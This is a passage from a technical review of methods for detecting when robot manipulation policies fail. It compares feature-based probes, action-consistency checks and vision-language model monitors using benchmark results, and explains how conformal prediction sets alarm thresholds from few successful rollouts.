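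LIBERO ends a rollout when the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run to the time limit. A detector could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly by counting steps. SAFE-MLP's score is a running total that can only rise, so it can also be higher for failures just because they last longer. To remove the effect of length, Gu and colleagues compared all rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one.

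For the real-robot test, they ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as closing a door, standing a cup upright and unfolding a cloth, without fine-tuning it on them. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task and held out three tasks. Because the numbers are equal, the detector cannot improve its score by recognising which tasks usually fail. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
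|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.587 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.802 | 0.595 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.522 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.620 | 0.458 |

In simulation, SAFE-MLP loses 0.034 on unseen tasks, while logpZO and random network distillation each lose almost 0.09. Gu and colleagues trained both of these detectors on the same data as SAFE, not only on successes as described in the previous section. They gave each detector one model of successes and one of failures, and used the difference as the score. Failure data and task variety are therefore not enough to explain SAFE's lead.

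A likelier explanation is that the methods have to learn different things. A model of what successful features look like must represent everything about them, including the objects in each training task, whereas a classifier can ignore anything that differs between tasks but not between success and failure. Gu and colleagues also conclude that logpZO and random network distillation overfit to the training tasks.

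SAFE's lead is less consistent than the averages suggest. Nearly three quarters of SAFE-MLP's advantage over logpZO on unseen tasks comes from OpenVLA, where SAFE-MLP scores 0.735 and logpZO scores 0.529. The two are level with π0, and logpZO is ahead with π0-FAST, 0.831 to 0.804. Each figure averages only three random choices of held-out tasks, and the results vary a good deal from one choice to another.

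The LIBERO tasks were also new only to the detector. The policies' developers had already fine-tuned them on that benchmark, so the features came from tasks the policies had been trained on. The kitchen robot's owner may ask for a chore that is new to both the detector and the policy.

The real-robot tests are closer to that situation, and SAFE-MLP's result falls to 0.642, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were more varied and their failures had less in common.

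None of these tests varies the number of training tasks, but Ma and colleagues later reran SAFE on LIBERO-10 with three training tasks instead of seven. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP scored 0.677 with π0 (0.733 in the original tests), 0.695 with π0-FAST (originally 0.804) and 0.545 with OpenVLA (originally 0.735). Having fewer training tasks is a plausible cause of the lower scores, although the recordings and other details also differed.

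### Finding the moment of failure with few labels

Ma and colleagues designed FailureSpot to avoid labelling correct behaviour as failure. Marking every frame by hand would solve the problem but takes a lot of work, so they first train the detector on rough labels computed from the policy's planned actions. One signal is the disagreement between successive action chunks,

$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\lVert a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{j}\right\rVert_2,$$

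where $K$ is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk and $M$ the number of overlapping actions compared. The other two signals are the average size of all planned actions and of those the robot executes. FailureSpot combines the three with their moving averages and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

It then uses the partly trained detector to choose which recordings people should label. For a frame with failure probability $p$, the uncertainty is the entropy $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.33 at $p = 0.9$. People label the recordings with the highest average uncertainty, up to 15% of those from the three training tasks, or about 22 of 150. If the robot misses the mug and then recovers, they mark the frames between the miss and the recovery as failure even though the attempt succeeds, which a single label for the whole rollout could not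 show.

The rough labels are unreliable by themselves. On unseen tasks, a detector trained only on them had a frame-by-frame AUROC of 0.733 with π0-FAST but 0.307 with π0, well below chance. The difference is probably due to how the policies fail. π0-FAST often swings its arm widely, which produces large, inconsistent actions, while π0 tends to repeat the same failed grasp with consistent plans.

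A few human labels corrected this. The table compares FailureSpot with SAFE on the seven unseen tasks, using the better-scoring network for each method.

| Policy | Frames: FailureSpot | Frames: SAFE | Whole rollouts: FailureSpot | Whole rollouts: SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.818 | 0.677 |
| π0-FAST | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.734 |
| OpenVLA | 0.665 | 0.677 | 0.561 | 0.572 |

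FailureSpot's gain is large with π0 but absent with OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. The frame scores may overstate every detector's performance, because late frames come mostly from failed attempts and a detector can score higher by tracking elapsed time. All the tests were in simulation.

### Detecting failures of a fine-tuned policy

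Collecting examples of failures can be expensive or dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that needs none, for policies that a company has fine-tuned on its own demonstrations. The detector uses two scores and raises an alarm if either passes its threshold.

The first score measures how far the policy's last-layer features lie from those it computed on the fine-tuning data. Each planned action in a chunk has its own feature vector $f_s$, and the score takes the largest distance among them:

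$$\max_s\,(f_s - \mu_s)^\top \Sigma_s^{-1} (f_s - \mu_s).$$

$\mu_s$ is the average vector for that position in the chunk, and $\Sigma_s$ describes how the vectors vary. This squared Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. In one dimension, for example, a deviation of 1 counts as 4 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but as 0.25 if it is 2.

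These policies start from random noise when they generate actions, so their features can change even when the image does not. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by computing the features with the same noise every time.

The second score is the disagreement between overlapping action chunks divided by the range of the planned movement. A one-centimetre mismatch therefore raises the score more during a slow, precise placement than during a fast reach. Heavy smoothing keeps a single change of plan from causing an alarm.

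Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on six real tasks and on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Neither score worked well in every case. With π0.5 on a long real kitchen task, the consistency score had an AUPRC of 0.99 and the feature distance 0.62. Combining them gave 0.74, so using both avoids the risk of relying on the worse score but can be less accurate than using the better one alone.

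On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the combination had an average AUPRC of 0.94. STAC, with 32 sampled plans per step, reached 1.00 but usually raised its alarms later. Seligmann and colleagues also computed a penalised detection time, the share of the attempt that has passed at the first alarm, or 1 if there is no alarm. A summary of this time and precision over all thresholds gave 0.18 for their detector and 0.31 for STAC, where lower is better. With π0.5, the consistency score alone did slightly better than the combination, with an AUPRC of 0.75 against 0.72.

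The detector adds little computation, about 3 milliseconds per plan for X-VLA and 1 millisecond for π0.5. But the company needs the fine-tuning data, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that the detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

These results cover new conditions but not new tasks, where the feature distance may be less reliable. Gu and colleagues tested a related Mahalanobis detector, which also used failures, and its AUROC fell from 0.803 on seen tasks to 0.675 on unseen ones.

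### Predicting a failure and naming it

Podolinsky and colleagues built VLA-TuG to warn of a mistake before it happens, giving the robot a chance to avoid it. It is a probe, a small network trained on the internal features of a larger one. For GR00T, it uses features from the middle of the model instead of the last layer, and averages them separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. A recurrent network turns these averages into a failure score and a predicted failure type.

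VLA-TuG labels every step before the failure in a failed rollout as failure and leaves later steps out of training. FailureSpot instead labels steps as failure only once the robot has gone wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues used the Gemini model to identify the failure time and type from video, which cost less than $50 for all 3,180 simulated rollouts and the real ones.

Their main score counts a failure as detected only if the alarm comes at or before the failure time. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate, for false alarm rates up to 40%, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. Random scores would get at most 0.2, the average false alarm rate over that range. On LIBERO-X, the researchers held out individual tasks, then new combinations of familiar skills and objects, and finally whole skills, such as pressing a button.

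| Test | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, seen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 0.751 | 0.479 | 0.755 | 0.349 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 0.705 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.512 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.646 | 0.404 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 0.670 | 0.470 | 0.647 | 0.412 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 0.678 | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.301 |
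| Real robot | 0.476 | 0.258 | 0.445 | 0.251 |

On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE-LSTM is largest on LIBERO-10 with π0.5 and, within LIBERO-X, on new skills. Both detectors do much worse on unseen tasks than on seen ones in every row. In the test with new tasks, the probe had trained on 175 others, so training on many different tasks does not close the gap. On the real robot, the probe barely beats random scores, although Podolinsky and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy itself on all eight tasks. This result is noisy because the test had few successful rollouts for each held-out task.

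The distance-based detector again did badly on unfamiliar tasks. On LIBERO-X, a Mahalanobis distance scored 0.159 on new skills. It had the best score of any detector on seen skills, 0.712, so an engineer who chose a detector by its results on familiar tasks would have picked it.

The choice of labels made a large difference. When Podolinsky and colleagues trained the same probe with SAFE's labels, its score on new skills fell from 0.390 to 0.216. When they labelled the steps shortly before the failure and everything after it, the score was 0.170. However, this scoring method favours early labels, because an alarm one frame after the arm turns towards the wrong bowl gets no credit, even if there is still time to stop the mug from reaching it.

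Identifying the kind of failure was even harder. On the real robot, the probe chose among five kinds, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the kinds, was 54.3% on seen tasks and 21.7% on unseen ones, where chance is 20%. Its top three guesses included the right answer 88.2% and 70.4% of the time, respectively, where chance is 60%. With new skills on LIBERO-X, first-guess accuracy fell from 33.6% to 20.3%, where chance is 14.3%.

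Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and failures that occurred without a prior alarm. The method found an acceptable threshold in at most 10 of the 14 LIBERO-X runs and otherwise reported that it could not meet the targets. In the runs where it found one, false alarms on unseen tasks stayed within the limit 40% to 86% of the time, depending on the limit. Two standard methods, which always set a threshold, met the same limits in at most 29% of runs.

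### Features with and without demonstrations

PrObe and these newer detectors all assume that a policy's features change recognisably when it fails, but their training prepares them for different kinds of novelty. Yeh and colleagues trained PrObe on one task at a time and tested it in new rooms, while Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on several tasks and tested it on others. Comparing their AUROC values therefore cannot show which detector is better.

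PrObe is also the only one of these detectors that takes new demonstrations as input once the robot is deployed. VLA-FAIL compares the robot's features with those from a company's fine-tuning demonstrations, which are fixed before an owner shows the robot anything. The features of a vision-language-action model already depend on its instruction, and VLA-TuG reads the instruction's features directly. But a demonstration also shows what a fully closed drawer looks like from the robot's camera, which the instruction "close the drawer" does not. PrObe's large lead over LSTMED on the button task also suggests that demonstrations help a detector.

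GR00T acted on the wrong object in 37% of its failures on LIBERO-X and used the wrong destination in another 12%. A detector that reads the policy's features may miss such errors, because a policy that misreads its instruction may have features resembling those of a successful attempt at a different task. PrObe can have the same problem, because it receives the demonstrations through the policy's own task embedding. None of the studies reports separate detection scores for wrong choices.

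A robot owner who demonstrates a new chore would benefit from a detector that is trained on many tasks, like SAFE, and uses the new demonstrations, like PrObe. None of these studies tests that combination.

### When the policy is closed

If a supplier runs its policy on its own servers and sends back only actions, feature-based detectors cannot work outside those servers. The robot's owner, or a company that builds on the policy, still has the camera images, the instruction and the actions.

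If the supplier sends whole action chunks, a detector can still check whether successive plans agree. In Gu and colleagues' three simulated tests, STAC-Single, a version of STAC that needs one plan per step, had an average AUROC of 0.737 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.795 for SAFE-MLP. On the real robot, STAC-Single's AUROC fell to 0.380, which is worse than chance (0.5).

Podolinsky and colleagues found a larger gap. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, STAC scored between 0.215 and 0.287 for early detection, and VLA-TuG between 0.390 and 0.470. ActProbe, a small network that reads the planned actions and the instruction, did worse than STAC in all three tests. In Seligmann and colleagues' results, by contrast, the consistency score often beat the feature distance. How much worse a detector does on a closed policy thus depends on whether that policy's failures make its plans erratic.

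Some policies generate action tokens before converting them to movements, but access to the probabilities of these tokens would not make up for the missing features. Gu and colleagues tried four scores based on these probabilities with OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and the best averaged 0.616 on unseen tasks. If a supplier sends only the next action, a detector cannot use the overlap between plans either.

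The supplier could keep its features private by running the detector itself and returning a failure score with each action. VLA-TuG would add about 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics card. Without a failure score, the owner can still pass the camera images and a task description to a separate model.

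## Asking a vision-language model whether the task is going well

A company can use a vision-language model as a monitor by sending it frames from the robot's camera and asking whether the robot is failing. The monitor needs a description of the owner's chore, but no training on that chore and no access to the policy.

The version by Agia and colleagues samples about one frame per second and sends the model all the frames sampled since the attempt began. It also sends text giving the task, the time limit and the time elapsed, because a slow robot halfway through a task can look like one that has stalled. The model writes its own questions about the video, answers them in detail, judges whether the robot can still finish in time, and ends with "ok" or "failure". An answer of "failure" stops the robot. Letting the model write the questions produced more accurate descriptions of the video than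 giving it a fixed list.

This kind of monitor can catch a policy that smoothly does the wrong thing, because the task description states the goal separately from the policy. Scores based on novelty or inconsistency tend to miss these errors. For example, if the description names the left bowl, the monitor can recognise a mug placed in the right bowl as an error. The monitor also doesn't use the policy's task embedding, so mistakes in the embedding don't carry over to it.

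The model's answers depend on a good description of the task. For a task in which a robot pushes a chair under a table, Agia and colleagues specified that the chair should move in a fairly straight line without turning, and that its seat should end up properly under the table. The kitchen robot's owner has given five demonstrations but no description. The owner could type one, or another model could write one from the demonstrations, but a mistake in it would affect every answer.

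The model also needs images that show how the scene has changed. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged every successful attempt as a failure when it received only the latest frame, but only 9% of them when it received the video. From a single frame, the model could not identify the lids or tell whether they had been closed, so it reported a failure once the time was up.

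### A fast check and a slow question

Agia and colleagues built a system called Sentinel that runs the video question in parallel with STAC, their check on whether successive plans agree. Either can raise the alarm. They use STAC to catch erratic movements, which can knock things over within seconds. They leave stalling and steadily doing the wrong thing to the slower video question because they consider these failures less urgent.

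| Test | Failures caught: STAC | Failures caught: video question | Failures caught: Sentinel | False alarms: STAC | False alarms: video question | False alarms: Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box, mainly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Close a box, mainly steady failures | 65% | 88% | 96% | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Cover an object with a cloth | 12% | 85% | 88% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
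| Push a chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The cloth test best shows the need to ask a vision-language model about the video. The policy usually let go of the cloth before reaching the object. STAC missed nearly all the failures because the policy's plans were consistent as it let go.

In the second test, the two halves seem to have missed different failures. If their misses were unrelated, Sentinel would miss $0.35 \times 0.12 \approx 4\%$ of failures, which matches the result. But because either half can raise the alarm, their false alarms add up. In the same test, the false alarm rates were 3% and 11% separately and 14% together.

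These results use a different model for the cloth task than for the others, because no single model worked well on all of them. On the box task with mainly erratic failures, GPT-4o had a false alarm rate of 9%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the cloth task, with the same kind of prompt, Claude's rate was 16% and GPT-4o's was 95%. Agia and colleagues could only guess why. One model may, for example, have been trained on more images like those from a particular simulator. A company would have to test both models on a task before choosing one, which it cannot do for a chore the robot's owner has just thought of.

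The models date from 2024, and Agia's 2026 dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the same system.

### Showing the model a successful run

A description may leave out details that are obvious in a demonstration, such as how much of the object the cloth should cover. Agia and colleagues therefore added a video of the robot succeeding at the cloth task and asked the model to compare the current attempt with it. In another variant, they added only images of the scene at the end of successful attempts. All the results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

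| What the model received | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and current video | 79% | 16% | 82% |
| The same, with a video of a success | 94% | 23% | 85% |
| The same, with images of successful endings | 76% | 7% | 86% |
| Majority vote of the three | 85% | 7% | 90% |

The success video helped the model catch more failures but also made it wrongly flag more successes as failures. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 34 failures and 44 successes. If so, the video helped the model catch five more failures and caused three more false alarms. The model may have treated harmless differences from the video as mistakes. With the images of successful endings, the model raised fewer false alarms but caught slightly fewer failures.

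Voting combined some of the benefits of each prompt but required three queries instead of one. If the three prompts had made unrelated mistakes, the majority would have been right about 93% of the time. It was right 90% of the time, so their mistakes seem to have overlapped only a little.

This is close to comparing an attempt with a demonstration, but the example video was easier to use than the owner's demonstrations would be because it showed the same robot in the same simulator. An owner might demonstrate the task by hand, possibly on video filmed from another angle, and the model would have to identify which differences matter.

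### Asking only when something looks unusual

A company can avoid constantly querying a vision-language model by using a less compute-intensive detector to decide when to query it. FIDeL (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026, *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*) first looks for visual anomalies and then uses a vision-language model to decide whether they matter.

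FIDeL divides each demonstration frame into patches and turns each patch into a feature vector. For every time step, it stores the mean and standard deviation of these vectors across the demonstrations. During an attempt, it measures how cheaply the current patches can be matched with the stored ones, a calculation known as optimal transport:

$$W_t = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{p,q}\gamma_{pq}\,c_t(p,q), \qquad \text{score} = \min_t W_t.$$

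Here $c_t(p,q)$ is the distance between stored patch $p$ at time $t$ and current patch $q$, scaled by the stored standard deviation. The weights $\gamma_{pq}$ determine which patches are matched, and every patch must be matched in full. Taking the minimum over $t$ finds the moment in the demonstrations that most resembles the current one, so a robot doesn't get a high score just for working slowly.

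When enough patches exceed their thresholds, FIDeL sends Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, the task description, the current frame, the matching demonstration frame and a heatmap of the suspicious patches. The model classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. Sentinel's basic prompt, by contrast, includes no part of a demonstration.

To test this, Rolland and colleagues recorded a dataset called BotFails, in which a person operates a real robot arm through ten tasks such as setting the table, pouring coffee and sorting screws. Some recordings contain harmless anomalies, such as someone walking past in the background, and others contain failures, such as a spilled cup. In a second test, an imitation policy performed a soldering task by itself.

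FIDeL's first stage detected anomalies of any kind with an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for logpZO. But when only real failures counted as correct alarms, the share of non-failure frames that the first stage left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points on soldering. Adding the vision-language model recovered much of this loss. Rolland and colleagues report that the complete system flagged 85.8% of failure frames and left 74.8% of the others unflagged. Its failure-detection accuracy on BotFails was 17.4 points higher than that of earlier methods.

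The first stage may still miss the mug in the wrong bowl. Optimal transport can match a patch with one elsewhere in the image, so if the two bowls look alike, moving the mug from one to the other mostly rearranges the same patches. The score could then stay low, so the vision-language model would never receive a question. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance can hide misplaced objects and small misalignments. FIDeL compares individual frames, so it can also miss actions performed in the wrong order, such as button presses.

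FIDeL would also have little data in a kitchen. It uses up to a few dozen demonstrations and reserves half of them for setting thresholds, so the owner's five demonstrations would leave two or three for the comparison.

### Does training on failures help?

Another option is to train the vision-language model for the job. Pacaud and colleagues trained a detector called Guardian on manufactured failures. It receives images from before and after each step and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They compared it with GPT-4o on three real-world benchmarks that Guardian had not trained on. Guardian judged completed steps correctly 86% of the time on RoboFail and 85% on RoboVQA, compared with 80% and 79% for GPT-4o. Both scored 77% on UR5-Fail, which is probably the closest of the three to the owner's situation because its failed steps come from a policy controlling a robot by itself.

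In a broader test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026), all five models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Those that could be compared with the general model they were built from also did worse than that model. The test covered 13 vision-language models and used 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of them real. About three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best average balanced accuracy, 0.77, followed by its open model Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and Guardian 0.63.

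The two tests may conflict because Guardian trained on before-and-after images of single steps, while most of the FailBench recordings are videos of whole attempts. Guardian may also have learned to recognise traces of how its training failures were made, a general risk that Navasardyan and colleagues point out. A company can't assume that a model trained on robot failures will do better in an unfamiliar place than a general model. The 0.77 may also understate what general models can now do, because the test did not include the largest ones available in 2026.

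### How long an answer takes

Agia and colleagues measured an average response time of 14.0 seconds for GPT-4o. Guardian is much smaller than GPT-4o and ran on a single data-centre graphics card. The table shows how far an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel while waiting for a response.

| Monitor | Time per answer | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with video | 14.0 s | 3.5 m |
| Guardian, with written reasoning | 4.3 s | 1.1 m |
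| Guardian, verdict only | 0.68 s | 17 cm |

A model trained with written reasoning loses little accuracy when it answers without writing the reasoning out. Guardian judged 81% of completed steps correctly this way, compared with 83% when it wrote out its reasoning. Even this faster version takes longer to answer than the half second allowed for an alarm in the earlier stopping-distance example. It also can't answer until the step is over, when the mug is already in the wrong bowl.

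Sentinel's video question raises alarms late for another reason. The model is prompted to declare a failure only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time, and Agia and colleagues queried it only twice per attempt. On the box task, which had a 24-second limit, the alarms came after about 21 or 22 seconds. On the cloth task, which had a 13-second limit, they came after about 12 seconds. These times come from recordings and cannot include the 14-second wait for GPT-4o, so a live answer would have arrived after the attempt had ended.

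An owner who gets a late answer can still move the mug out of the wrong bowl, but a late answer cannot prevent a spill. *ReAP* also points out that large vision-language monitors need substantially more computation than small networks that score every step. On LIBERO-10, its small image-based detector was faster and more accurate than RoboMeter, a pre-trained progress model that the paper chose for comparison partly because of its low delay.

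### Small gaps and missed contact

Half-closed drawers are hard for these models to detect, judging by the closest available tests. Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors were nearly perfect when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. In one UR5-Fail example, Guardian judged that the robot had grasped a plate that it had missed.

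These monitors should therefore be better at detecting a mug in the wrong bowl than a drawer left slightly open. PrObe also performed poorly on the drawer, so adding a vision-language model would not necessarily correct that weakness.

Sharper images help somewhat. At the resolution Yeh and colleagues used, a 5-millimetre gap was less than one pixel wide, but it would span 8 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 1.2 metres. Guardian classified 83% of steps correctly when each camera view was a separate image, and 74% when the views were combined into one. However, when Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the recordings to the part of the scene that decided the outcome, the best model improved by only 2.4 percentage points. More reasoning did not help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer explanations than right ones.

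Mistakes of this kind add up when a robot relies on the model after every step. If a task needs six correct checks and each is right 90% of the time, the chance that all six are right is $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. *PLanAR* (2026) tested several models on a sorting task, using a system that plans, acts and checks its own progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max almost never completed the task, mainly because they were unreliable at checking what the robot had done.

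### False alarms

The video question's false alarm rates of 0% to 11% in the Sentinel table are for the model and prompts that worked best on each task. With the same basic prompt on the cloth task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged every success. FIDeL's 74.8% means that about a quarter of the frames without a failure still set off an alarm. Its false alarm rate could be higher if counted by whole attempts, since one wrongly flagged frame is enough to make a successful attempt count as a false alarm.

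A monitor that raises false alarms can make a robot succeed less often than it would with no monitor. Pacaud and colleagues tested a general vision-language model and Guardian, a version they trained further, as monitors for a real robot on three tasks. The robot could retry up to three times after a reported failure. Under normal conditions, it succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without a monitor and 44 with Guardian, but only 28 with the general model, because that model was poor at distinguishing success from failure. When a person moved or swapped objects during the attempt, successes rose from 9 without a monitor to 25 with the general model and 38 with Guardian.

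The newer models in FailBench tended to make the opposite mistake, calling an attempt a success when the evidence was ambiguous. This reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 instead misjudged 23% of successes and 23% of failures, and the policy failed in 20 of 100 attempts, the model would catch about 15 failures and raise about 18 false alarms, so more than half its alarms would be wrong.

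## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on the alarm

Most of the detectors described so far produce a score, and an engineer has to decide how high it can rise before the robot reacts. Conformal prediction can choose this threshold from a limited number of successful rollouts, and it bounds the false alarm rate.

### Nineteen successful rollouts

Suppose the company will accept false alarms in 10% of successful rollouts. It first records 19 successes that played no part in training the detector. The detector scores every frame, and the engineer keeps only the highest score from each rollout, because one frame above the threshold is enough to raise an alarm. The engineer then sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as the threshold. With $n$ rollouts and an accepted false alarm rate $\alpha$, the right rank is

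$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$.

If the robot's next successful rollout happens under the same conditions as the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking from lowest to highest. The rollout raises an alarm only if that score exceeds the 18th smallest of the old scores, which means taking 19th or 20th place, and the chance of that is 2 in 20. This holds however good or bad the detector is, but it requires the 20 rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the probabilities.

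The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts the company might have recorded. If the robot happened to work unusually smoothly in those 19, the threshold will be too low. Overall, there is about an 8% chance that the threshold will cause false alarms in more than 20% of later successes.

Ranking individual frames requires fewer rollouts than ranking whole rollouts, but it sets the false-alarm rate per frame, while an owner notices how often attempts are interrupted. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026), which returns a robot to an earlier state after an alarm, pools the frame scores from ten successful rollouts and sets the threshold so that 0.1% of the frames exceed it. A 30-second attempt at 30 frames per second has 900 frames. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, 59% of successful attempts of this length would raise an alarm.

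Neighbouring frames tend to cross the threshold together, so the actual share of frames above it is lower. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, this share averaged about 2%, although the method does not guarantee this. When they let 5% of frames exceed the threshold, average balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.51, which is barely better than chance.

### A threshold that changes during the attempt

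Many scores rise at difficult moments, such as the grasp, even when all goes well. A fixed threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp is too lenient while the robot carries the mug. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al.) and SAFE (Gu et al.) therefore use a threshold that varies with time. This is especially important for SAFE-MLP because its running total can never exceed the number of steps so far, so a fixed threshold of 30 could not raise an alarm before step 31.

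To build the varying threshold, Xu and colleagues divide the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$. The width is either the same at every step or the largest deviation from the average at that step, leaving out the most extreme rollouts. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, they find its greatest rise above the average,

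$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$

Each rollout is now a single number again, so the ranking argument applies. The engineer picks the value $h$ at the right rank, and the threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,w_t$. (Xu and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that would measure dips below the average.)

Suppose scores from successful rollouts average 2.0 at the grasp, with a width of 1.0, and 0.5 during the carry, with a width of 0.2. If $h = 1.5$, the threshold is 3.5 at the grasp and 0.8 during the carry. A score of 1.2 would then raise an alarm while the robot is carrying the mug but not while it is grasping it.

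Xu and colleagues tested a varying threshold on STAC, the check on successive plans, which originally had a fixed one. The average alarm came earlier in all eight simulated settings. On the nut-and-peg task in familiar conditions, it moved from step 352 to step 119, while an average successful run takes 151 steps. Accuracy improved in only five of the eight settings, by a measure that gives failures more weight the rarer they are.

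A varying threshold also works only if the robot does each step at a similar time in the new environment. If the grasp came at second 4 in the company's rooms but comes at second 7 in the kitchen, the score's normal peak during the grasp will be compared with the low threshold meant for the carry, which may cause a false alarm.

### Calibrating with five demonstrations

The owner of the kitchen robot has supplied five demonstrations. Even if the company could treat them as successful rollouts, they would support only a weak guarantee. The highest usable threshold is the highest of the five scores, and a sixth success has a 1 in 6 chance of beating it. With $n$ rollouts, the lowest false alarm rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is

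$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the engineer asks for 10% anyway, the formula gives rank 6, which does not exist. Only an infinite threshold then meets the guarantee, so the detector never raises an alarm.

| Successful rollouts | Lowest guaranteed false alarm rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 13% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 99 | 1% | Below 0.1% |

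The last column applies when the threshold is the highest recorded score. The actual rate exceeds 20% only if every recorded rollout falls among the lowest-scoring 80% of successes, which has probability $0.8^n$.

A varying threshold needs more data because it splits the rollouts between estimating the average and setting $h$. With two demonstrations for the average and three for $h$, the lowest false-alarm rate it can guarantee is 1 in 4. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% on their real robot, which takes at least 19 successes for $h$ alone, but they had between 12 and 18 in five of their eight set-ups. They found that changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real tasks, because with so few rollouts the calculation kept giving the same value.

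More demonstrations would not fully solve the problem, because the robot's rollouts differ from a person's demonstrations. A person moves fluently and may use a bare hand, while the robot may hesitate above the mug and still succeed. If the robot's good attempts score higher than the demonstrations, the false alarm rate could be far above 1 in 6. If the unfamiliar hand raises the demonstrations' scores, the threshold will be too high and the detector will miss errors. PrObe also takes the demonstrations as input, and each one would look unusually normal when compared with a set that includes it, so the engineer would have to compare each demonstration with only the other four.

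Successes the company records in its own rooms, however many, are not exchangeable with successes in the kitchen, and even a modest shift in the scores can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.41, the 18th smallest of the 19 recorded scores, and the kitchen's lighting adds 0.15 to every score. Any success that would have peaked above 0.26 in the company's rooms now raises an alarm. If nine of the 19 recorded successes peaked above 0.26, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to nearly half.

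The company could recover part of the guarantee by ranking rooms instead of rollouts. It would keep 19 rooms out of the detector's training and record one success in each. The kitchen would be the twentieth room, and the ranking argument would hold if the kitchen were like another random pick from the same collection. The benchmark built by Yeh and colleagues has enough simulated rooms for this on several tasks, although they did not use it this way. However, the 10% false-alarm rate would be an average over kitchens, so one owner in ten could get an alarm on every good attempt while the other nine never got any.

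The company could also recalibrate as the robot accumulates successes in the kitchen. At first, the detector would have to record its scores without interrupting the robot. Otherwise its alarms would cut short the successes with the highest scores, and the company would calibrate only on the rest.

### Thresholds on real robot arms

Xu and colleagues compared thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions with thresholds calibrated in the same conditions as the test. In simulation, the thresholds from familiar conditions worked well even after a bump had moved the camera. On the real robot, they flagged most attempts with an unfamiliar or crumpled towel, including successful ones, and calibrating in the changed conditions helped.

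To set those better thresholds, the robot first had to produce successes in the new conditions. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues used 17 successes, which takes about 29 attempts at the policy's 58% success rate. For one of the two policies in the cleaning task, they used 20 successes, which takes about 38 attempts at a 52% success rate. If an owner has to sit through that many attempts before the detector works, the robot can hardly be called few-shot.

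Calibrating on slow, jerky successes may also raise the threshold so high that more failures go undetected.

### No limit on missed errors

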